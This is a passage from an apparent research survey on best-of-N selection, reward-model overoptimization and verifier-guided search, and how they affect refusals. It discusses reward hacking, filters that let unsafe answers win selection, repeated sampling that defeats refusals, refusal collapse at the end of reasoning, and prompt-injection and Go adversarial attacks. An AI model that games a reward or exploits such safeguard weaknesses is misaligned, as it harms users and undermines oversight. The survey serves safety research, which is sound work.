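The usual measure of how hard it optimizes is the KL divergence between the answers that users receive and the answers the model would have given in a single draw. If no two answers score the same, best-of-N multiplies an answer's probability by $N u^{N-1}$, where the rank $u$ is the share of the model's own answers that it beats. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the returned answers gives

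$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$

or 1.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) at N = 16 and 8.2 nats at N = 10,000.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, though many papers treat it as exact. It is accurate when the model almost never writes the same answer twice. With two equally likely answers, the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N becomes. Refusals could easily have the same effect. If a model gives one stock refusal in half its draws and the reward model ranks that refusal highest, the true divergence levels off at 0.69 nats while the formula's value keeps growing.

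This time, we draw the answers in the three-answer example from the reference model, before any preference tuning. The odd harmful string comes up once in 10,000 draws, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 6 instead of −3.

| N | KL bound (nats) | Refusal returned | Odd string returned | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30% | 0.01% | −1.5 | −1.5 |
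| 4 | 0.6 | 76% | 0.04% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 99.5% | 0.2% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 90.5% | 9.5% | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 37% | 63% | 4.5 | −1.2 |

A small search serves as safety training here. Selecting the best of 16 samples by the learned reward turns a model that usually complies into one that almost always refuses. The refusal rate peaks at N = 23. By N = 10,000, the true reward is almost back to its starting value, while the proxy reward is at its highest.

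Selection goes wrong at a much smaller N if the developer has already tuned the model on the same reward model, because tuning also favored the odd string. Best-of-64 selection returns the string 68% of the time with the tuned model, but only 0.6% of the time with the untuned one. The tuned model refuses most often at N = 1, and its refusal rate is already slightly lower at N = 2.

### The overoptimization curve

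Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, designed the experiment that later work builds on. Measuring true reward takes many human judgements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimized against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model. The answers came from GPT-3 series models.

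The gold reward first rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the curves that fitted best were

$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$

for best-of-N and for reinforcement learning. The constants differ between the two methods, and this beta is not the KL penalty. The best-of-N curve is a parabola, so the gold reward returns to its starting level at twice the distance of the peak, which is four times the KL divergence. If the peak came at N = 32, for instance, all the gains would be gone by about N = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the parabola using data up to N = 1,000 and then ran a test up to N = 60,000, which bore out the prediction.

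Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data, for which its scores are no longer related to quality. The odd string is an extreme example of such an answer. Noise in the proxy can't explain the fall by itself. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the noise would make selection less effective, but the gold reward would still rise.

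Larger proxy reward models and more training data raised the peak gold reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger answering model gained less from selection than a smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N to have the same effect, and Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence can't be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods. A KL limit that proved safe in reinforcement learning is therefore a poor guide to a safe N.

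Preference tuning without a reward model shows the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning curve to DPO-type methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of gold reward.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the gold and proxy models are similar networks and may share mistakes that a person would notice. The gold-model design also leaves out any gap between the answers people choose and the answers they want.

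Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one and test it on newer models. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters and their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The peak gold reward grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the data barely distinguish the two, but $\sqrt{M}$ and $M$ fitted much worse. The pattern also held when noise reversed a third of the labels.

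Growth of this kind is very slow. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. In their theoretical model, where the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed, the gain from any method of selection is at most

$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards, $K$ is the KL divergence and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Optimizing beyond $K \approx \log(pM)$ brings no further gain and risks a loss. For best-of-N, $K$ is about $\log N$, so the useful number of candidates grows roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. A reward model trained on a huge set of ordinary conversations, with only a few hundred examples of some kind of harm, may thus support a large N for most requests and a much smaller one for requests about that harm.

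### Choosing N

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) consider a setting $\theta$, such as N, that raises both the expected proxy reward and the KL divergence as it increases. They say inference-time reward hacking occurs when there is a threshold beyond which the expected true reward is lower than at the threshold, even though the proxy reward and KL divergence keep rising. The best value of $\theta$ is then the threshold.

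They give a theorem that, as N grows, the true reward either moves in one direction or reverses exactly once. They state it for any bounded true reward, which is too general. Suppose answers are good if their proxy rank is between 0.5 and 0.9 or above 0.99, and bad otherwise. The chance of returning a good answer then rises from 41% at N = 1 to 63% at N = 3, falls to 29% at N = 25, and passes 99% by N = 500. The theorem does hold for best-of-N when the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy rank rises. A reward model that is reliable on ordinary answers and wrong only about the highest-ranked ones would meet this condition.

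When there is a single peak, one can find it with a modest amount of extra data. The method of Khalaf and colleagues, HedgeTune, takes a sample of answers with both proxy and true rewards, converts the proxy rewards to ranks, and solves

$\int_0^1 r_t(u)\,(1 + N \log u)\,u^{N-1}\,du = 0$

where $r_t(u)$ is the true reward at rank $u$. The left side is the rate at which the expected true reward changes with N. The true rewards might come from a stronger model that is too expensive to run on every request.

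They also apply the method to two softer versions of best-of-N. Soft best-of-N draws N answers and picks one with probability proportional to $\exp(\lambda r)$, so the choice is nearly random when $\lambda$ is low and close to ordinary best-of-N when it is high. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of candidates, and its output distribution is very close to the one that KL-regularized tuning aims for. A developer could use it to try different penalties without retraining the model.

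One experiment used 60,000 answers to a single prompt and set the true reward equal to the proxy except among the top-scoring answers, where the true reward fell as the proxy rose. When the two rewards disagreed on only the top 5% of answers, well-tuned soft best-of-N achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N once N reached about 50. A more realistic test used small proxies trained on labels from an established reward model, with and without noise. In some runs the true reward rose and then fell, and tuning N or $\lambda$ avoided the fall. When a proxy conflicted with the true reward from the start, it was best not to select at all.

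Rare failures are a serious problem for this approach. In the three-answer example, a calibration sample of 1,000 answers has only a 9.5% chance of containing the odd string. If the string is absent, increasing N always appears to help, so the method would recommend the largest N available. Calibration protects only against errors common enough to appear in the sample, and the most dangerous outputs of a safety-trained model may well be rarer than that.

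### Coverage and pessimism

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how good any selection method can be when the reward model is imperfect. Their answer depends on two quantities. The first is $\varepsilon$, the root-mean-square error of the reward model on answers drawn from the base model (the model that writes the candidates). The second is coverage, which measures how readily the base model produces the answers one would like to select:

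$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$

where $\pi^*$ is the desired distribution. A low number means good coverage. If the aim is to refuse every time, in the base model's own wordings, then $C$ is one divided by the base model's refusal rate. It is 3.3 in the example, 100 for a model that refuses once in 100 draws, and about 1 for a model with strong refusal training.

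Leaving out constants and logarithms, they bound the shortfall of best-of-N in true reward by

$\frac{R_{\max}\,C}{N} + \sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$

where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. The first term is the risk of never drawing a good answer, and it shrinks as N grows. The second is the risk of picking an answer that the reward model overrates, and it grows. No method can guarantee a shortfall much below $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$, and best-of-N generally can't reach even that, because N has to control both terms at once. Even with the best N, its guaranteed shortfall shrinks only as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. If a developer made the reward model 1,000 times more accurate, the guarantee for best-of-N would improve 100-fold and that for an ideal method 1,000-fold.

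Their own algorithm separates the two jobs by adding a second setting, beta, which controls how cautiously it treats high scores.

1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Find the threshold $\lambda$ at which the average of $\max(0, (\hat r - \lambda)/\beta)$ over the answers is 1, where $\hat r$ is an answer's score. This quantity is the answer's weight.
3. Go through a batch of answers and accept each with probability proportional to its weight. Return the first one accepted.

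An answer's weight rises linearly with its score, whereas in ordinary KL-regularized tuning it rises exponentially. This limits how much weight a single overrated answer can gain. In the three-answer example with beta at 1, the algorithm refuses 99.9% of the time and returns the odd string 0.07% of the time, and raising N to 10,000 or a million doesn't change these figures. But the developer still has to choose beta well, because at 0.001 the algorithm returns the odd string 40% of the time.

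Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH), and the mathematics and chemistry questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The table shows the percentage change in GSM8K accuracy relative to single draws for one small model, Phi-3-Mini.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best of 8,192 | Pessimistic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | +0.9 |
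| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-N made the answers worse than no selection, while the new, more cautious algorithm avoided this damage but showed no clear gain over no selection. With the two strongest reward models, the methods performed equally well within the margin of error. The quality of the reward model mattered far more than the selection method. The comparison somewhat favors the new algorithm, because the researchers picked its best beta but held N at 8,192 for best-of-N.

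Another remedy is to train several reward models and use them together. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) argues against this because such ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it, and because organizations typically train only one reward model per domain. It proposes a form of pessimism that works with a single, unmodified reward model.

### Win rate or average reward

Sriraman and Block dispute the conclusion that best-of-N is suboptimal, objecting to the measures behind it. Developers usually train reward models on comparisons and judge language models by win rate, so the size of a reward has no clear meaning. For example, multiplying every score by ten changes a reward model's squared error but not which answer wins. Sriraman and Block instead measure a reward model's error by how often it misjudges which of two typical answers is better. By this measure, no method does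 better than well-tuned best-of-N, up to a logarithmic factor.

Making N too large still does harm, because the part of their bound due to misjudged answers grows in proportion to N. Their fix is to draw N answers, keep the top-scoring fraction 1/M for some chosen number M, and return one of those at random. In the example with M = 10, this gives a refusal 99.9% of the time and the odd string 0.1% of the time, for any large N. The rule can make an answer at most about M times as likely as under the base model, whereas best-of-N can make it N times as likely. So if one draw in 10,000 from the base model is harmful, the rule with M = 10 returns a harmful answer at most about once in 1,000 requests.

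As a measure of safety, however, win rate is a poor choice. It counts a slightly clumsy answer and a set of dangerous instructions as the same single loss. A system that gave the best possible answer 999 times out of 1,000 and dangerous instructions once would lose at most a tenth of a percentage point. Sriraman and Block explain that the earlier proofs against best-of-N rely on rare outputs whose rewards are very far off, and that these hardly affect win rate. Rare outputs with extreme consequences are exactly what refusal training is for, so on questions of safety the average-reward analysis is the more relevant of the two. (Their fix is attractive under either measure.)

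### Rare harmful outputs in many draws

None of the experiments so far measured refusals. Gao et al., Khalaf et al. and Aouad et al. scored the general quality of answers, and Huang et al. mostly scored correctness. Balashankar et al. tested harmlessness, but measured it by win rates. How the other results apply to safety depends on how selection affects outputs that are both harmful and rare.

If each draw is harmful with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one harmful output in N draws is $1 - (1-p)^N$. For $p$ = 0.1%, this is 1.6% at N = 16, 9.5% at N = 100 and 63% at N = 1,000. In general, the chance is about 63% when N = $1/p$ and about 95% when N = $3/p$.

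The selector then determines what a user receives. A random pick leaves the risk of a harmful output at $p$. As in the earlier bank account example, a selector that always ranks harmful outputs last cuts the risk to $p^N$, and one that always ranks them first raises it to $1 - (1-p)^N$.

A real reward model is likely to be a mixture, ranking most harmful outputs low and a few of them far too high. Let $s$ be the share of draws that are safe and $q$ the share that are harmful but score above everything else. The risk is then

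$(1 - s - q)^N + 1 - (1-q)^N$

As N grows, the first part falls quickly and the second rises slowly. To keep both small, N must be several times $1/s$ but far below $1/q$. In the example, $s$ is 0.3 and $q$ is 0.0001, which leaves a wide range of suitable N. If the model already refuses 99% of the time and $q$ is the same, the risk is lowest at N = 2 and rises with each further draw. Developers choose a larger N to get better answers to ordinary requests, which may slightly weaken refusals in a well-trained model.

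A person who asks the same question repeatedly and reads every reply can pick out the one they want without a reward model, so their chance of getting it is the full $1 - (1-p)^N$. Training can greatly lower this chance. A defence in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) cut the success rate of 7,200 repeated attempts from 98% to 14% on Llama2-7B and from 82% to 12% on Gemma2-2B.

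Safety tests that draw one answer per prompt miss this effect. In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, Luo and Gowda (2026) drew up to five answers per prompt from several small models and counted a prompt as a failure if an automatic judge rated any answer harmful. The failure rate rose with the number of draws, mostly over the first few. They suggest that about three draws are enough to reveal most of the observable failures.

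That advice suits prompts on which a model fails often. If a model fails on a prompt once in 1,000 draws, three draws have only a 0.3% chance of revealing it. A curve that levels off doesn't show that the remaining prompts are safe either, because failure rates differ between prompts. Two models can each fail in 1% of single draws, where one has a 1% chance of failing on each draw, whatever the prompt, and the other always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest. Over 100 draws, the first fails at least once on 63% of prompts and the second still on 1%. A single-draw test can't distinguish these models, though they would behave very differently under best-of-N with a bad selector.

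### Filtering for safety, then ranking for quality

In many systems, a safety model rejects the answers it classifies as harmful, and a reward model ranks the rest. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) study what happens when the safety model makes mistakes. They use the term "safety hacking" for cases where the system returns an unsafe answer that the safety model failed to reject.

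Such failures have two stages. The filter first lets some unsafe answers through, and the ranking may then prefer them. For any score $t$, the system is certain to return an unsafe answer if at least one unsafe answer that passed the filter scores above $t$ and no safe one does. The probability of this event is

$(1 - \Psi_A(t))^N - (1 - \Psi_A(t) - \Psi_B(t))^N$

where $\Psi_A(t)$ is the chance that a single draw is safe, passes the filter and scores above $t$, and $\Psi_B(t)$ is the same for unsafe answers. If 1% of draws are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe answer, the system returns an unsafe answer at least 63% of the time at N = 100 and 99% at N = 500.

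Best-of-N selection can favor unsafe answers even if they don't score higher on average. Suppose every draw passes the filter, 1% of draws are unsafe, and scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 for both groups, but with a standard deviation of 1 for safe answers and 2 for unsafe ones. Above a score of 4, unsafe answers outnumber safe ones about seven to one. Best of 10,000 then returns an unsafe answer at least 65% of the time, compared with 1% for a single draw. Unsafe answers could plausibly have the wider spread, since a reward model trained mostly on acceptable text has been trained on few of them.

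A good average score in testing offers little protection when N is large. Wachi and colleagues construct cases in which the filter and the reward model both have arbitrarily small average errors on typical answers, yet a large enough N makes failure almost certain. If the filter passes one unsafe answer per 1,000 draws and the reward model ranks it first, 3,000 draws are enough for a 95% failure rate.

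In their experiments with language models, they separated two factors: the chance that the candidates include an unsafe answer that passed the filter, and the chance that this answer then outranks every safe one. The second factor grew with N and caused the rise in failures. They saw the same pattern with a different safety filter.

They also examine the cautious kind of selection that Huang and colleagues proposed, applied after the filter. Let $\kappa$ be the share of unsafe answers among those the filter passes, and let $C$ now measure how strongly the final selection concentrates on some of those answers, with 1 meaning no selection. The final risk differs from $\kappa$ by at most $\sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)}$, whatever N is. This bound is loose. For example, picking at random from the top fifth has a $C$ of 5, so if $\kappa$ is 1%, the bound allows a risk of up to 21%, while the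 simpler argument about multiplication gives a limit of 5%.

This kind of caution limits how much the ranking adds to the filter's mistakes, but it can't remove those mistakes. It also isn't always safer than plain best-of-N. If the reward model ranks the remaining unsafe answers last, plain best-of-N discards nearly all of them, while a cautious selector may keep some. These results also assume that the program draws complete answers independently, so they don't cover beam search or Monte Carlo tree search.

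## Experiments with tree search and long reasoning

Best-of-N compares only complete answers, but a system can also use extra computation while it is still writing an answer. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) divides methods for using more computation at inference time into internal and external ones. In internal methods, the model writes a long chain of thought before it answers. In external methods, a program samples or searches using a reward model.

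The language model writes one token at a time in both tree search and long reasoning, but only external methods such as tree search optimize a learned score at inference time. A long chain of thought is ordinary sampling of a longer text, however much optimization went into training the model to write it.

### How search over steps works

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, describe step-level beam search, in which a step is roughly a line or paragraph of a solution:

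1. The model writes K candidate first steps.
2. A verifier, which is a learned score for partial answers, rates each one.
3. The program keeps the best b and deletes the rest.
4. The model writes K/b continuations of each survivor, and the cycle repeats until the surviving answers are finished.

Two common kinds of verifier are process reward models, which predict whether each step is correct, and outcome-supervised value models, which predict whether a partial answer will end in a correct one. Monte Carlo tree search can rely less on such predictions, because it finishes a partial answer, scores it and credits the result to every step that led there.

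A search can't recover a step it has deleted, so selection mistakes compound. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) defines a partial answer as viable if some continuation of it reaches the correct result. A search that keeps one candidate per step succeeds only if that candidate stays viable throughout, so its chance of success is the product of the chances of staying viable at each step. If the risk of losing viability is 2% per step, the chance of success is 82% over 10 steps and 36% over 50.

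A step fails either because the model wrote no viable candidate or because a dead end outscored all the viable ones. Generating more candidates makes the first failure rarer but adds dead ends, any of which may score highly by chance. Keeping several partial answers makes the second failure rarer, because that many dead ends must then outscore every viable candidate.

Errors compound across steps in ordinary sampling as well as in search, so compounding alone is not a reason to avoid search. As an invented example, suppose the model writes a viable next step 90% of the time, the verifier picks a dead end 2% of the time at each step, and best-of-8 uses a final selector that finds a correct answer in 90% of the batches that contain one. On a 10-step problem, a single draw succeeds 35% of the time, best-of-8 87% and search 82%. On a 30-step problem, they succeed 4%, 26% and 55% of the time.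 Search can help more on long problems, provided the verifier stays that accurate.

Errors can also build up when the program deletes nothing. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, study a program that draws each token in proportion to the model's own probability times the verifier's estimate of how well texts with that beginning turn out. With exact estimates, the program samples correctly from the reward-weighted reference model. But if each letter should be A or B with equal probability, and the verifier overrates any text that ends in A by 10%, the program writes A 52.4% of the time. This error would be hard to notice over ten letters. Over 10,000 letters, the program writes about 5,240 As, while a correct program would rarely write more than 5,100, so their outputs hardly overlap.

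In another of their examples, the estimates are correct but arrive one step late, so they give no guidance about the next token. A safety verifier could easily be late in this way if a sentence only turns out to be harmful once the next one completes it. A late score still shows that the previous step was a mistake, so their algorithm, VGB, sometimes deletes the last step and goes back. It sets the probabilities of these moves so that a broad class of verifier errors no longer grows with length. Backtracking gives an autoregressive model some of a diffusion model's freedom to revise while denoising. In tests on balanced brackets and Python test cases, VGB came closer to the target distribution than simpler methods did.

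### When more search stops helping

Yu and colleagues compared beam search with plain repeated sampling on mathematics problems, using two 7-billion-parameter models. They counted a problem as solved if any finished answer was right. With one finished answer on GSM8K, search guided by a process reward model was more than 20 points ahead. With 16 it was behind, and with 32 it trailed by about 5 points on GSM8K and nearly 30 on the harder MATH set. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches they analysed, the model had written viable steps at some stage, but the search dropped them because the verifier ranked them too low.

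Their measure favors repeated sampling, because a real system must also pick the right answer out of the 32. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) made a fairer comparison by using the same process reward model to guide every method on 23 sets of problems. Best-of-8 averaged 72.7%, the better of two beam searches 71.9% and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2%. The differences were not statistically significant, but the tree searches generated far more text. At least one of the eight answers was correct 79.8% of the time, so a better reward model would have improved best-of-8 too. The reward model's scores correlated with final correctness at about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier, so tree search has to discard its first partial solutions when the scores are least reliable.

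The results on difficulty seem to conflict. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) found that beam search got worse on easy questions as the budget grew but beat best-of-N on harder ones, whereas Yu and colleagues found the largest losses on hard problems. This is probably because the baselines differed. The 2024 paper compared beam search with best-of-N, which also depends on a verifier, while Yu and colleagues compared search with a perfect choice among the samples. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy also stayed flat or fell with wider beams in the larger models GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B.

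Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, offer a formula for when to stop. If one candidate is correct, its quality exceeds the others' by $\Delta$, and every score carries independent normal noise of size $\sigma$, they predict that search helps up to

$\hat{n} = 1 + \exp(\Delta^2 / 2\sigma^2)$

candidates and is likely to do harm beyond that. For a gap of twice the noise, the limit is about eight. Their assumptions don't support the second half of the prediction, however. As with best-of-N, independent noise makes selection less useful but not harmful: with one correct candidate among 100, picking the highest score still finds it 32% of the time, against 1% for a random pick. For harm, the verifier must err in a more systematic way, for example by preferring fluent nonsense.

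Their experiments do show harm from wider search. They tested three models on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, rating steps by the model's own confidence in its text. Widening the beam from one to four left one model's score unchanged and lowered the other two by 5.4 and 3.9 points. When a trained process reward model rated the steps instead, the same search raised the same models' scores by 3.4 to 8.9 points.

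Imperfect verifiers also limit the simplest kind of search, which resamples until an answer passes a test. If a share $p$ of answers is correct and a share $f$ of the wrong ones also passes, the accepted answer is correct with probability $p/(p + (1-p)f)$, however many times the program tries. For $f$ = 10%, this probability is 91% for a model that is right half the time and 34% for one that is right 5% of the time. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, using programming problems with incomplete unit tests. When they penalized wrong answers, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

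Joo and Klabjan propose a remedy that needs no retraining. Their method keeps partial answers that score well and differ from one another, on the theory that a verifier that overrates one text will probably overrate similar ones. This improved search that scores each step by 17–35% on average.

None of these experiments measured refusals, but a hypothetical example shows how search over steps could affect them. Suppose a model begins to comply with a harmful request 5% of the time, and in 90% of those cases stops and refuses at the second step. A single draw then gives harmful help 0.5% of the time. Suppose also that outputs are chosen by a score that measures progress on the task, and so ranks any compliant text above any refusal. Best-of-16 returns harmful help 7.7% of the time. A search that draws 16 first steps, keeps the best, and then draws 16 second steps returns it 46% of the time,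 for about the same amount of writing. Best-of-16 needs one draw that complies at both steps, while the search gets 16 tries at each step. As with best-of-N, a score that ranked refusals first would make harmful help rarer.

### Refusal during long reasoning

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, then a fixed marker that closes it, then the answer. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) studied where in this sequence a model stops being likely to refuse. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations at one token to estimate the probability that it will refuse. The training set had 256 examples, a mix of refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones. The probe classified more than 95% of new examples correctly.

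The researchers then applied the probe to every token of the reasoning. In models with weak safety training, the refusal score rose gradually and levelled off about as high as in related, well-aligned models, then fell sharply over the last few tokens, around the marker that ends the reasoning. Well-aligned models such as Qwen3-Thinking showed little or no drop. When the researchers cut the reasoning short and forced an answer, the score dropped less and the models refused more often.

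Yin and colleagues traced the collapse to a small number of attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Switching off 3% of the heads brought the attack success rate below 10%. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that this can damage other abilities, and they prefer to fine-tune the model on the examples where the score drops furthest. The table shows attack success rates for two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on a benchmark of direct harmful requests.

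| Training | Examples | 8-billion model | 7-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 32.0% | 31.2% |
| Largest drops only | 700 | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| Full safety set | 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% |

The 700 examples cost at most one point on a general knowledge and reasoning test, against two or more for the full set.

The probe may detect harmful topics rather than an intention to refuse. In its training data, every refusal followed a harmful request and every ordinary answer followed a harmless one, so detecting harmful topics would have worked equally well. If so, the plateau shows only that the model recognizes the harm. The repairs are better evidence because they changed what the models wrote. 700 examples were enough, which suggests that most of what a refusal requires was already in the weights.

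### Does more reasoning make models more robust?

In January 2025, OpenAI researchers reported encouraging results in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues). They attacked o1-preview and o1-mini while varying how much the models reasoned, without training them against the attacks. On tasks with a clear right answer, such as arithmetic with misleading text inserted into the prompt, attacks generally succeeded less often as reasoning increased, and in many cases they almost never succeeded at the highest levels. The same happened when the models read web pages containing hostile instructions.

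Forty human testers also tried to obtain forbidden content from o1-preview, without knowing which level of reasoning it was using. They needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The increase wasn't steady, since they needed 16.8, 15.6 and 15.9 attempts at the three levels in between.

More reasoning did little to stop an automated attacker that reworded harmful requests. The attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the grading, because the reworded requests often no longer broke the model's policy. They also caution that reasoning helps a model apply a rule in an unfamiliar case only if the model already knows the rule and the rule covers the case.

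*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on 12 open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, with thinking budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. The largest budget raised one model's resistance to instructions hidden in a document from 35% to 75%. Refusal rates on plainly harmful requests hardly changed, which largely agrees with the earlier paper. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of these requests at every budget.

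Wu and colleagues found the opposite trend when they judged the chain of thought instead of the final answer. As the reasoning budget grew, one model's resistance to hidden instructions fell from about 90% to below 20%, and refusal scores on harmful requests fell by 20% to 40%. Much of this decline follows from how they count failures, because each extra token, like each extra draw, is another chance to fail. If the risk is 0.01% per token, the total risk is about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. The result doesn't contradict OpenAI's, which concerns final answers, but it matters where users can read the reasoning or where a model calls tools while it is still thinking.

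The two studies also differ in how they lengthen the reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues requested more effort from models that OpenAI had trained to reason at length. Wu and colleagues stopped the thinking at a fixed limit, or inserted a word that prompted the model to continue. In their tests of hidden instructions, the prompt also told the model to ignore such text, so the model had a clear rule to apply as it reasoned. A request for harmful help usually comes with no such rule, so the model depends on its safety training.

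*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) hypothesizes that extra computation helps more when the attacked input resembles the training data, so models that training has already made robust gain most. This would explain most of these results. Less robust models also gained when the researchers made the attack milder. If the hypothesis is right, long reasoning multiplies the effect of safety training but can't replace it. Yin and colleagues found an extreme case, in which weakly trained models refused more often with less thinking.

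### Go as a controlled case

In the board game Go, researchers can measure failure exactly and increase search almost without limit. KataGo, the strongest open Go program, combines a policy network that proposes moves, a value network that estimates the chance of winning, and Monte Carlo tree search. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The opponent loses to human amateurs but beats KataGo by steering the game into positions that the value network evaluates incorrectly. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the decisive loss.

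More search helped the program, but the benefit grew slowly. The table shows the share of games won by the most successful attackers against several versions of the program. A visit is one position examined during the search.

| Program attacked | Visits per move | Attacker wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| | 1 million | 82% |
| | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo December 2023, trained on known attacks | 4,096 | 65% |
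| | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo May 2024, more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer instead of a convolutional network | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo plays better than any human at 4,096 visits per move, and a move with 10 million visits can take over an hour. More search doesn't remove the weakness because KataGo scores the positions it reaches with the same value network. If that network misjudges a whole family of positions, averaging its scores for thousands of them gives the same wrong answer until the search looks far enough ahead to reach the loss.

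The later rows come mostly from *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024); the December 2023 results also appear in *Beyond the Board* (2024). Each version of the program faced a different attacker, so the table doesn't rank the defences. For each defence, training against a known attacker nearly eliminated its wins, but a newly trained attacker then found a variant that worked. After the nine rounds, one new attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits, with under 5% of the defender's computation, but only 4% at 4,096. Defence and search together made some attacks much harder. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that a network mixing convolutional and transformer layers greatly reduced a known attack's success rate from about 70%.

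Language models are in some ways at a disadvantage compared with KataGo. Go search follows exact rules and can reach positions where the true result is known, whereas a search over partial answers usually has only a learned score to judge them by, even once they are complete. But an attacker in Go needs just one weakness that the program can't detect in time, while a chatbot's developer can add filters and monitoring and have the chatbot refuse to continue.

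### Training with the search and adding it later

When a developer trains reasoning end to end, the model writes a chain of thought and an answer, a reward rates the result, and training adjusts the probabilities of all the tokens, including those in the chain of thought. A safety reward can therefore shape how the model reasons about a request. When a developer adds tree search to a finished model, the model has not been trained for that search. It learned to refuse from training on single answers, and the verifier was trained on partial answers that may look quite different from those a long search selects.

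End-to-end training protects only the behavior it rewards. Yin and colleagues found the collapse both in models that learned to reason through rewards for correct answers and in models that learned by imitating a stronger model's reasoning. The Go program KataGo shows a further limit, because attackers beat it even though it trains with its search. Its policy network learns to imitate the search's choices, and its value network learns from the resulting games. The attackers won by reaching positions that had almost never occurred in KataGo's games against itself.

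The obvious response is to add an attacker to the training, and *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that this works for language models. The researchers trained a model and an automated attacker against each other, and the model's resistance to prompt injection rose almost steadily on tests outside the training set. A Go program given nine rounds of similar training also beat every earlier attacker. Its weakness reappeared only when Tseng and colleagues froze the program and trained a new attacker against it, which is a harder test than a fixed set of held-out attacks.

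## Comparative tests of autoregressive and diffusion language models

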